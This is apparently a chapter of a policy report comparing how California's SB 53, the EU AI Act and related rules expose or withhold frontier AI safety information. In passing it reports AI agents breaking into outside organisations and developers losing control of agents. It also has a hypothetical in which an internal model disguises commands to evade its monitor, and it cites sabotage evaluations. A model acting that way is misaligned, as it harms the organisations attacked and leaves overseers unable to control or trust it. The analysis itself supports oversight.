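On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other intrusions by its agents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over these cyberattacks. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its title page, not SB 53. A business can violate the unfair competition law by breaking another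 statute, so SB 53 could still play a part. A watchdog's complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which a later section covers, relied on SB 53 directly.

Bonta may have relied on other laws because SB 53 provides only for a penalty, so a state that mainly wants a developer to change how it tests its models needs another legal basis. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants court orders against OpenAI, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

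Bonta's allegations resemble objections that an outsider might make. He claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, an objection about accuracy, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies, an objection about breach. But he had facts that an outsider would lack. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also complains that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson had said in October that the company would provide information about the Hugging Face incident, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published its findings. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK reported them.

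### Which employees can speak, and to whom

Employees could give outsiders the independent check they lack, but SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who trains models, or a salesperson who sees an alarming memo, may well not qualify.

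California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of the law, including SB 53, but they have no protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. An employee on Northfield's safety team would be protected for telling the attorney general that the company's tests were so weak that they created a specific and substantial danger to the public. A colleague in another department with the same worry would first have to find a violation. Objections about adequacy are already the hardest for outsiders to bring before an official, and they are also the ones most insiders have the least protection for raising.

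The list of people whom a protected employee may tell is short:

- the attorney general;
- a federal authority;
- a superior at the company;
- another qualifying employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

SB 53's list of those to whom employees can report with protection leaves out the press, the public, watchdog groups and the Office of Emergency Services. It also leaves out state legislators, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who give evidence of a violation to a public body holding a hearing or an inquiry. An employee who sent a journalist proof that her company had misreported a test would have no protection under SB 53.

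Employees who do qualify get substantial protection. Once an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors at least quarterly. These rules make a problem more likely to reach someone who can correct it, even if the public never hears of it.

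### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 have publication requirements similar to those in California's law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Dunne (2026), in a commentary from George Washington University, thinks the states probably coordinated, because the laws share their scope, definitions and core obligations.

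The differences Dunne identifies concern oversight more than publication. New York combines incident reporting with an oversight office, and Illinois adds independent audits. An outsider with a complaint might therefore find an official in New York, or an auditor under Illinois's law, who knows more than she does. But if the shared obligations include California's open wording, she has more places to take an objection without a more precise promise to base it on.

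More states may pass similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around implementing and publishing safety frameworks, and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three laws. Researchers could compare developers more easily if they all published the same type of document, although two companies can describe their approach to the same subject so differently that a comparison shows little.

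### The recommendations of November 2026

On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations that go well beyond disclosure. The state's Government Operations Agency had prepared them with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, among them the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the sociologist Alondra Nelson. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature acts on them.

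An outsider's position would change most under the proposal for the state to set baseline standards that all the companies must follow. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that independent testing would apply throughout training, development and deployment. The biologist who thinks Northfield's written exam is too weak currently has no legal standard to judge it against. If the state required practical tests and the legislature attached a penalty, she could take the same complaint to the attorney general as a violation. Much would depend on how precise the standards were, because a state requirement for "appropriate safeguards" would be as vague as a company's promise of them.

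Other proposals would fill gaps in SB 53. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists among them:

- wider reporting of safety incidents, with 48 hours instead of 15 days to report the critical ones;
- whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees;
- a duty to disclose how much computing power a company uses to automate AI development;
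- a state power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model.

The change for former employees could matter a great deal to outsiders, since people often speak more freely about a company after leaving it. It would matter less if the law still protected only disclosures to officials and colleagues.

Most of the new information would go to the state. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verification bodies would give their unredacted findings to regulators. A shorter deadline for incident reports would help officials respond, but journalists would gain nothing from it as long as the reports stayed confidential. The case for this arrangement is that officials can act on details that would be dangerous to publish, but outsiders would have to trust them to do so.

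California legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Any that pass will probably go to the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, because Newsom is about to leave office.

### The federal push against state laws

Congress could preempt, or override, much of this, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. A proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws failed in July 2025. Later that year, 36 attorneys general opposed a preemption clause in the annual defence bill (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court (The Signal, *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse*, 2026).

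By mid-2026 some supporters of preemption were offering to keep the states' disclosure rules as federal requirements. On 2 June OpenAI published a blueprint under which Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the states (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft Great American AI Act the same week. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's frontier provisions closely track the three state laws, though it considers the bill's prospects uncertain.

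Under a law like that, outsiders might still get frameworks and transparency reports much like today's, but a different body would handle their objections. LawAI reports that the draft puts the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation in charge of its transparency and audit rules. A watchdog group that now writes to California's attorney general might have to persuade that agency instead, with no state to turn to if it declined to act. Developers could reasonably answer that one national rule is easier to follow, and that readers benefit if every company reports under the same one.

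ArcaMax reports that the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, with a three-year sunset. That wording seems to threaten Newsom's new recommendations more than SB 53's publication duties. A state standard for how companies train and test models regulates development directly, but a state could at least argue that requiring a report at release does not.

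Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to California's, and developers can then choose to follow the federal rule instead. A developer that breaks the federal rule after choosing it also violates SB 53, so California's attorney general can still take a large developer to court.

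## What the European Union makes public and what it sends to regulators

The European Union's AI Act goes further than SB 53 because it requires developers to reduce severe risks as well as describe how they handle them. But most of the resulting documents go to officials. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gained the power to enforce those duties a year later.

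Article 53 covers every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Article 55 adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Commission another way. The Act and the Code together determine who receives each document, as follows.

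| Document | Who must receive it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Nothing |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | Nothing |
| Summary of training content | Everyone | The whole summary |
| Safety framework (under the Code) | The AI Office | A summary, on a condition |
| Model Report (under the Code) | The AI Office | A summary, on the same condition |
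| Serious-incident reports | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing |

### What every developer has to document

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer must keep technical documentation up to date but only has to hand it over when an authority asks. *Annex XI* (2024) lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture and number of parameters. The documentation must also cover the computing power used in training, so the AI Office can find out whether a model crosses the threshold, while outsiders still have to estimate the amount.

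For models with systemic risk, the annex requires much more, including a detailed description of the developer's evaluations, with their criteria, metrics and results. This part, reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, also covers adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The biologist who thinks Northfield AI's written exam is too weak would want this document, but the Act gives her no right to see it.

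Companies that build products on a model receive different information. It must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, although the minimum list in Annex XII, also reproduced by DATUREX, mostly covers what they need to make their products work. The list includes the maximum input length and the type and origin of the training data, but not the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

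The public gets a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train the model. Under the template the AI Office issued in July 2025, developers name their main datasets, say whether they used their customers' data or text written by other models, and list the web domains from which they collected the most content (for large companies, the top 10 percent). They give the total amount of data only in broad ranges.

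This summary is mainly useful for copyright disputes. A newspaper can check whether its website is listed and then ask whether the developer respected its rights. The biologist might see that Northfield collected text from a large archive of scientific papers, but she couldn't tell whether the company had filtered out the papers most useful for making a pathogen. Article 53 also requires developers to have a copyright policy, but not to publish it.

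The Code's Transparency chapter could have made more of this material public. It gives developers a standard form for their documentation, which they keep for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. But in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories were only "encouraged to consider" whether they could disclose the information to the public. The final version of the chapter also only encourages this, so a developer can comply without publishing any of the documentation.

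### What the riskiest models add

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack, but it doesn't require developers to publish anything.

It does, however, provide a legal basis for objecting that a framework is inadequate, which SB 53 does not. Even if Northfield follows its framework, the AI Office could find that the framework does not mitigate the risks enough and that Northfield has therefore broken the law.

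The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turned these broad duties into specific documents. In its framework, a signatory has to set out tiers of risk, justify its criteria for accepting a risk, describe the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when it will have a model that reaches a higher tier than its existing ones. The Code requires the framework to be "state-of-the-art", so a signatory can't comply just by describing whatever it already does.

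The Model Report applies the framework to one model. The developer must justify in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe its evaluations and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official with Northfield's samples could see that the test of biological skills was a written exam. The developer also includes any available reports from outside evaluators or, if it used none, explains why the Code allowed this.

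The AI Office normally receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. It can let a developer acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days later if the developer first submits an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. So even the regulator may wait three weeks after a release for the test results.

The Code's rules on incidents reach events that California's definitions miss. A signatory has to report a model's involvement in:

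- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it;
- a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days;
- a death within ten days;
- serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment within 15 days.

If someone stole a frontier model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would have to report the theft to the AI Office but not to California. The Code does not require the developer to tell the public.

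### A duty to publish "if and insofar as necessary"

Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove material to protect their safeguards or sensitive commercial information. They do not have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed.

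The developer first decides whether the condition applies. Northfield could reason that the AI Office already has the full report, so publishing a summary would do nothing more to control risk. A watchdog group could answer that outsiders often find flaws that a company and its regulator have missed, so publication is necessary to assess the risk. The wording allows both readings. The AI Office could settle this by telling signatories which reading it will accept, but an outsider can't force it to choose.

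A signatory that publishes a summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. A sentence with as little detail as SB 53 allows in a transparency report might meet this requirement, but in the EU an official has the full report and could detect a misleading summary by comparing the two.

Only signatories have this conditional duty. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Article 55 still requires a company that does not sign to mitigate systemic risk, but it does not require the company to publish a framework. A Californian statute may therefore give Europeans more published safety information about some of these companies than European law does.

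### Keeping track of changes

The Code is stricter than SB 53 about revisions. Developers must record every framework update in a changelog, with a version number, a date, and an explanation of how and why they changed the framework. Northfield would have to record its change from "will test" to "may test" even if it considered the change only a clarification.

A signatory must also give the AI Office the unredacted updated framework within five business days of confirming it. In the earlier example, Northfield dropped its promise of outside tests nine days before it released an untested model. The AI Office would have had the new text before the release, in time to ask about it.

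No such deadline applies to publication. The duty to publish summaries also covers updates, but only on the same condition, and a developer might leave the changelog out of the summary. Outsiders do best when both the EU and California rules cover a company, because California requires it to publish the new framework within 30 days.

### Who has a right to complain

Article 89 of the Act gives one group outside government, "downstream providers", a formal right to complain that the developer of a general-purpose model has broken the law (the article is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 89 Monitoring Actions*). Downstream providers are companies that build their own AI systems on somebody else's model, such as a firm that sells a legal research tool running on Northfield's. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026)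 confirms that they can complain about any of the duties in Articles 53 to 55, including the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

The firm receives the information in Annex XII, which would help it notice if Northfield had misdescribed the model's input limits. But it doesn't receive the Model Report, so it would rarely know enough to allege that Northfield had underestimated the risk of a biological attack. It also depends on Northfield for its product, and to complain it has to identify itself to the Commission. The Commission treats complaints confidentially, but a small customer might well worry that Northfield would guess who had complained.

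A campaign group could try to qualify by releasing a simple chatbot built on Northfield's model. This is plausible because the Act's definition of a provider includes those who offer a system free of charge, although the Commission might see it as a ruse. If it qualified, the group would gain the right to complain and perhaps a claim to the Annex XII information, but it would still lack the evidence about severe risks.

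The Act also lets a scientific panel that advises the AI Office issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* adds that at least a simple majority of members must agree, which means 31 votes on a full panel of 60. The Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter but does not have to.

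The panel may be the most promising audience for an outsider with good technical evidence. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page shows that most members work in academia, and the members include Samwald and Bengio, who helped write the Code. A researcher who found that Northfield's model readily coached novices could send the panel her results, and its alerts can include information it gathered itself. But she has no right to a reply, and the members have signed confidentiality declarations that limit what they could tell her about the outcome.

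Ordinary people and campaign groups have no equivalent channel. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to any individual or organisation, but its instructions exclude complaints about Articles 53 to 55. It does accept complaints about AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, these include most systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot.

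This distinction between a system and a model determines which complaints users can make through the tool. A user could complain that Northfield's chatbot failed to identify itself as a machine, since that rule applies to systems, but not that Northfield had never properly tested the underlying model for its ability to help with weapons. The AI Office doesn't have to act on an eligible complaint. But if a national authority asks it to look into a system, the Office must say within four months whether it will act, and give reasons if it won't.

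A group without formal standing can still write to the AI Office. Recital 162 of the AI Act confirms that the office can investigate developers on its own initiative, so a well-documented letter could start an inquiry. The group could also persuade a downstream company to file the complaint, or a member of the European Parliament to ask the Commission about it. If the Commission ignored the letter, the group could complain to the European Ombudsman, who can investigate maladministration but cannot order the Commission to act against a developer. A Californian watchdog is in a similar position, because the attorney general doesn't have to act on its complaint either.

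Insiders have a better route than the public. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports from people "professionally connected" to a developer and lets them answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are. Unlike SB 53's special protections, it is not limited to safety staff. But the reports go to the AI Office, so the public learns of them only if the office or the whistleblower discloses them.

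### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. In serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts the maximum fine for model developers at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3 percent is €600 million, far more than California's $1 million per violation.

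The office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because he is a lawyer who represents model developers and saw the process from their side. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mondaq warns that a model developer could be fined for ignoring one or giving a misleading answer.

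One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. Outsiders could have objected to the missing summaries themselves, because the law requires companies to publish them and anyone can see when they haven't. They would only have had to rule out exceptions, such as the extra time the Act gives for models released before August 2025. This is a good argument for requiring public documents even when they contain little, because their absence is easy to prove.

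The other set of requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received such requests after their AI agents broke into outside organisations during the summer. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, had not verified the report, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the companies when she described the requests.

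These cases may test the Act's scope. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the AI Office therefore has no power over the incidents. But Article 55 refers to systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. If the lawyers are right, neither the public nor the regulator has a firm right to know what a developer's unreleased models did, however much damage they caused.

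Reports and legal commentary up to early December 2026 mention no fine and no finding that a model developer had broken these rules. Four months is a short time for a case of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes rules, in force since 10 August, that let a developer respond in writing to preliminary findings before the Commission fines it. The lack of a decision is therefore weak evidence of how strict the office will be.

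### Whether a regulator can object for the public

Defenders of the European arrangement can argue that outsiders don't need the documents as long as a capable official reads them. The AI Office can see an unredacted account of how a model performed on a test of weapons knowledge, which would be reckless to publish. It can question the developer, test the model with independent experts and impose a serious penalty. In Bovens's terms, it is an accountability forum, unlike the readers of a system card. The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), so it won't have to rely entirely on developers' results.

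The first months offer some support for this view. If the Euronews report is right, the AI Office received voluntary documents from two of the most powerful developers, found them inadequate and demanded more. A watchdog group dissatisfied with the same documents could have done little beyond criticizing them.

But under this defence, outsiders have to trust the regulator instead of the developer. The public knows about the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic mainly because a journalist reported them. When reporters asked in September, the Commission declined to give details of particular models. If the AI Office says nothing about Northfield for two years, outsiders can't tell whether it read the Model Report and was satisfied, raised objections and won concessions, or never read the report at all. The last is plausible. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*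 reports that 40 people there work on AI safety, and they oversee some of the richest companies in the world.

The office could also be lenient with a developer for reasons unrelated to safety. Help Net Security notes that the new powers could worsen already tense relations between the Commission and large American companies. A regulator might drop a sound case to avoid a trade dispute, or pursue a weak one to look tough. Members of the European Parliament could hold the Commission to account for either only if they knew the case existed.

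Some of this secrecy is easier to defend than the rest. Details that would help an attacker should stay with officials, and a company under investigation can reasonably object to publicity before anyone has found against it. Neither reason justifies withholding the subject, length and outcome of a closed inquiry. If the AI Office published those, along with how many Model Reports it received and questioned each year, outsiders could judge whether it was using its power to demand answers, though they still couldn't judge Northfield's biological tests.

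## What trade-secret and security exemptions withhold

Suppose Northfield AI's latest model did alarmingly well on a test of biological-weapons knowledge. The public might never learn of the result. Northfield could redact it from a published document, report it only to officials, or leave it out if no rule requires its disclosure. Readers can see a redaction and may know that a confidential report exists, but they usually can't tell when a result has been left out.

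### What SB 53 lets developers redact

In SB 53, the California Legislature allows developers to redact their frameworks and transparency reports where this is necessary to protect:

- their trade secrets;
- their cybersecurity;
- public safety;
- the national security of the United States.

Developers may also redact whatever another federal or state law requires them to keep secret. "Necessary" is a strict standard, but the developer is the first to apply it. The clause also doesn't require anyone to weigh the company's interest against the public's. Northfield can therefore redact a trade secret even if it is the only fact that would show its safeguards are inadequate.

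A developer must describe what kind of material it redacted and why, but only as far as the reason for the redaction allows. Northfield could write that it had removed two paragraphs on test methods to protect public safety. If it thought that even mentioning test methods would help an attacker, it could say less.

The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years. This may be the most useful part of the clause, because a company that falsely claims an exemption to hide an embarrassing result must still preserve the evidence. California's attorney general could then compare a redacted 2026 report with the full text in a 2029 investigation.

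Developers seldom need to redact a transparency report, because a bare summary can leave out the worst test result. Unless leaving it out made the summary materially misleading, the developer would not have to mark or justify the omission, or keep the missing details. A developer that wants to avoid awkward questions is therefore better off writing a vague report than redacting a detailed one.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have kept out of print

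Some of the best-documented redactions are in Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage, in which a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting safety research. The first of these, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk from the company's models was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic gave the unredacted text to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions.

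METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considers how much Anthropic redacted, whether its stated reasons were right, whether it balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of the hidden material affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR approved of the redactions. They were fairly small, Anthropic had marked each one in place, and they covered matters such as how Anthropic filters its training data and how its models differ from one generation to the next.

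Some of the hidden material did matter to the assessment, though. Anthropic had redacted an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Claude Opus 4, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. This information helped METR judge how capable Opus 4 was and whether the report's conclusions also applied to Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared the information with METR, but readers still had to rely on METR's judgement of it.

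In its early 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic redacted five passages, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) notes that one of the four contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive. To make that redaction in a document required by SB 53, a developer would have to argue that the passage was a trade secret, because the law does not allow redactions for commercial sensitivity alone. METR thought none of the five passages would have greatly improved the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have published part of one with little downside.

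METR also learned important things that were never in the report, and so were not among Anthropic's redactions. It asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and received private answers. One answer revealed methodological problems in an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The model had probably done worse than the published score, which was reassuring about the model but made METR slightly more suspicious of the report's other experiments. Another answer revealed that an automated check of the environments used to train the model had failed to run on 4 percent of them. The public knows about both problems because METR wrote about them. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included such information in the report.

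Evaluators withhold material too. METR redacted parts of one of its own reports after OpenAI reviewed the text. According to Lucas Sato, who works at METR, the redactions included details of the assurances METR had requested and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato says none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. They still left readers with less evidence for judging the model's reasoning themselves.

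These cases probably show redaction at its best, since both companies let an outside body see the full material and comment on what was missing, neither of which SB 53 requires.

### What only the state may read

California exempts three kinds of report from its Public Records Act: reports of critical safety incidents, summaries of risk assessments about internal use, and reports from protected employees. The legislature justified the exemptions by saying these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

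The risk of helping attackers justifies withholding some details for a time, but the exemption covers every report in full and never expires. Even if Northfield had fixed the problem behind an incident two years ago and its report contained nothing useful to an attacker, a journalist would still have no right to read it.

The three kinds of report are not equally secret within government.

| Report | Who else in government may receive it | Annual statistics from January 2027 |
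|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incidents | The legislature, the governor, federal and state agencies | From the Office of Emergency Services |
| Protected employees' reports | The same bodies | From the attorney general |
| Summaries of internal-use assessments | The law names nobody | None |

Only Office of Emergency Services staff with a specific need to know may read reports about internal use. So although legislators can receive a report of an incident involving an unreleased model, SB 53 gives them no way to obtain the developer's own assessment of how dangerous that model is.

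The annual statistics must be anonymised and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because there are only a few large developers, even a simple table might identify one of them, so officials may feel obliged to publish very little. A count of zero would also be ambiguous, since it could mean either that no model had deceived its developer or that every developer had decided its own case fell outside the definition.

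### Confidentiality under the AI Act

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to keep confidential the information they obtain. It protects trade secrets and other confidential business information, public and national security, and the effectiveness of inspections and investigations. Articles 53 and 55 extend this protection to whatever model developers hand over, so it covers Northfield's technical documentation and its Model Report.

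Article 78 makes an exception where EU trade-secret law permits disclosure, such as to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Officials must also request only the data they strictly need. But the article restricts the people who receive the information, not the company that supplied it, so Northfield could choose to publish its entire Model Report the day after sending it to the AI Office.

The public summary of training content protects trade secrets by not requiring some details at all, so a developer can withhold them without redacting anything. Recital 107 of the Act calls for a summary that is comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, to take account of trade secrets. The AI Office followed this approach in its template, so developers give data volumes only in broad ranges. They must say whether they licensed content from rights holders, but they don't have to name the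 rights holders.

### Who can take secrecy to court

Freedom-of-information laws let outsiders contest secrecy. If a US federal agency refuses to release a document, the requester can sue. The agency then has to justify the refusal, and the judge can read the document in private before ruling. California's Public Records Act also lets requesters sue, and those who win can recover their legal fees.

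Neither law helps someone who wants to read the redacted part of Northfield's framework, because the full text belongs to a private company. Only California's attorney general could challenge the redaction under SB 53, by arguing that it was unnecessary and that the published framework therefore did not comply.

A state office holds incident reports, so a journalist could sue for one under the Public Records Act, but SB 53 exempts every such report, whatever it contains. The judge would decide only whether the document was an incident report, so the journalist could not win by arguing that the report was harmless or that the public badly needed to see it.

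Europeans have a somewhat better chance. Under Regulation 1049/2001, EU citizens and residents can ask the Commission for documents it holds, including those from companies. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A requester can ask it to reconsider, and then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

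The biologist who doubts Northfield's written exam could use this procedure to request the relevant pages of the Model Report. She might well lose, because EU courts have allowed the Commission to presume that whole categories of documents, such as its merger files, are confidential, and the Commission might claim the same for Model Reports. But she could at least argue before a judge that the public interest favors disclosure.

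### Following one internal finding through both systems

Suppose Northfield's engineers use an unreleased model to write software inside the company. The model disguises some of its commands so that the monitoring program won't flag them, and an engineer discovers this a week later. Nobody is hurt, and the model has not accessed any outside system.

In California, Northfield would have to decide whether this deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, which would make it a critical safety incident. If its managers decided it did not, they would not have to file an incident report. Otherwise, they would send the Office of Emergency Services a short report noting that the incident involved internal use.

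Northfield might also include the finding in the regular summary of internal-use assessments it sends to the office, but SB 53 doesn't explicitly require a new assessment after an episode like this. If Northfield later released the model, the transparency report might cover the episode in one sentence, or not at all.

In the EU, Northfield could argue that the Act does not yet apply because the model has not gone on the market. Even if the AI Office rejected that argument, or the model was already on sale, the episode would probably not be a serious incident, since it involved no death, serious harm or cybersecurity breach. But the Code treats loss of control over a model as a systemic risk, so Northfield might have to discuss the finding in its Model Report. The AI Office would read that discussion but would have to keep it confidential under Article 78.

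The most that a member of the public could expect to see under these rules is:

- the general passage in Northfield's framework on how it manages internal use;
- a revised framework with a justification, if Northfield made a material change in response;
- one more incident in California's annual statistics, if Northfield had reported it and the office had reviewed it;
- a summary of the model's risk assessments, if Northfield released the model in California;
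- a summary of the Model Report, if Northfield considered publishing one necessary under the Code.

Someone who collected all five might still not learn that the model had evaded its monitoring. If Northfield announced that no model had ever done so, the attorney general could use the company's confidential incident report to disprove the claim, but a journalist who suspected it was false would need someone to leak the report.

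### xAI's case against compulsory disclosure

A court can also keep information hidden by blocking a law that requires companies to publish it. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, wants the courts to block AB 2013, a California law on training data that took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary covering 12 topics, including the sources or owners of their datasets, their size, and whether the developers cleaned or altered the data. It exempts certain security, aviation and defence systems but, unlike SB 53, has no redaction clause.

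Training data matters for severe risks as well as copyright. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against a model helping with biological or chemical weapons. Outsiders would learn from an AB 2013 summary only in general terms whether a company has done so, and they would struggle to check it. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a model can memorise a document without ever reproducing it, so questioning the model reveals little about its training data.

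xAI sued on 29 December 2025. In its complaint it called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. The company made three constitutional claims:

- **Property:** the state would destroy its trade secrets without paying compensation.
- **Free speech:** the state would force it to speak.
- **Vagueness:** the law does not make clear what a developer has to publish.

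On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had relied on hypothetical examples. It had not claimed that its own datasets were unique or its data-cleaning methods distinctive. He was not persuaded by the vagueness claim either, partly because xAI had used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" throughout its complaint.

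The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. US courts apply tests of different strictness to laws that compel speech. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people decide whether to use a product, so he applied the less demanding intermediate test. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim, but a company must show it is likely to win before a court will suspend a law.

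Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing, which suggests that developers can comply without giving away secrets. xAI also posted a limited summary the day after it sued. But these summaries may do developers little harm because they contain so little. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into broad sources such as public material, partnerships and users. If the state demanded more detail, xAI's objection would be stronger.

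The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges appeared sceptical of the company and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily, and developers must comply with it in the meantime.

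The court's reasoning could matter more than the result. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad free-speech ruling for the company could endanger SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Even the intermediate test would give developers a stronger basis for suing. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the brief in which the institute supports a more relaxed test for laws that require accurate information about commercial products.

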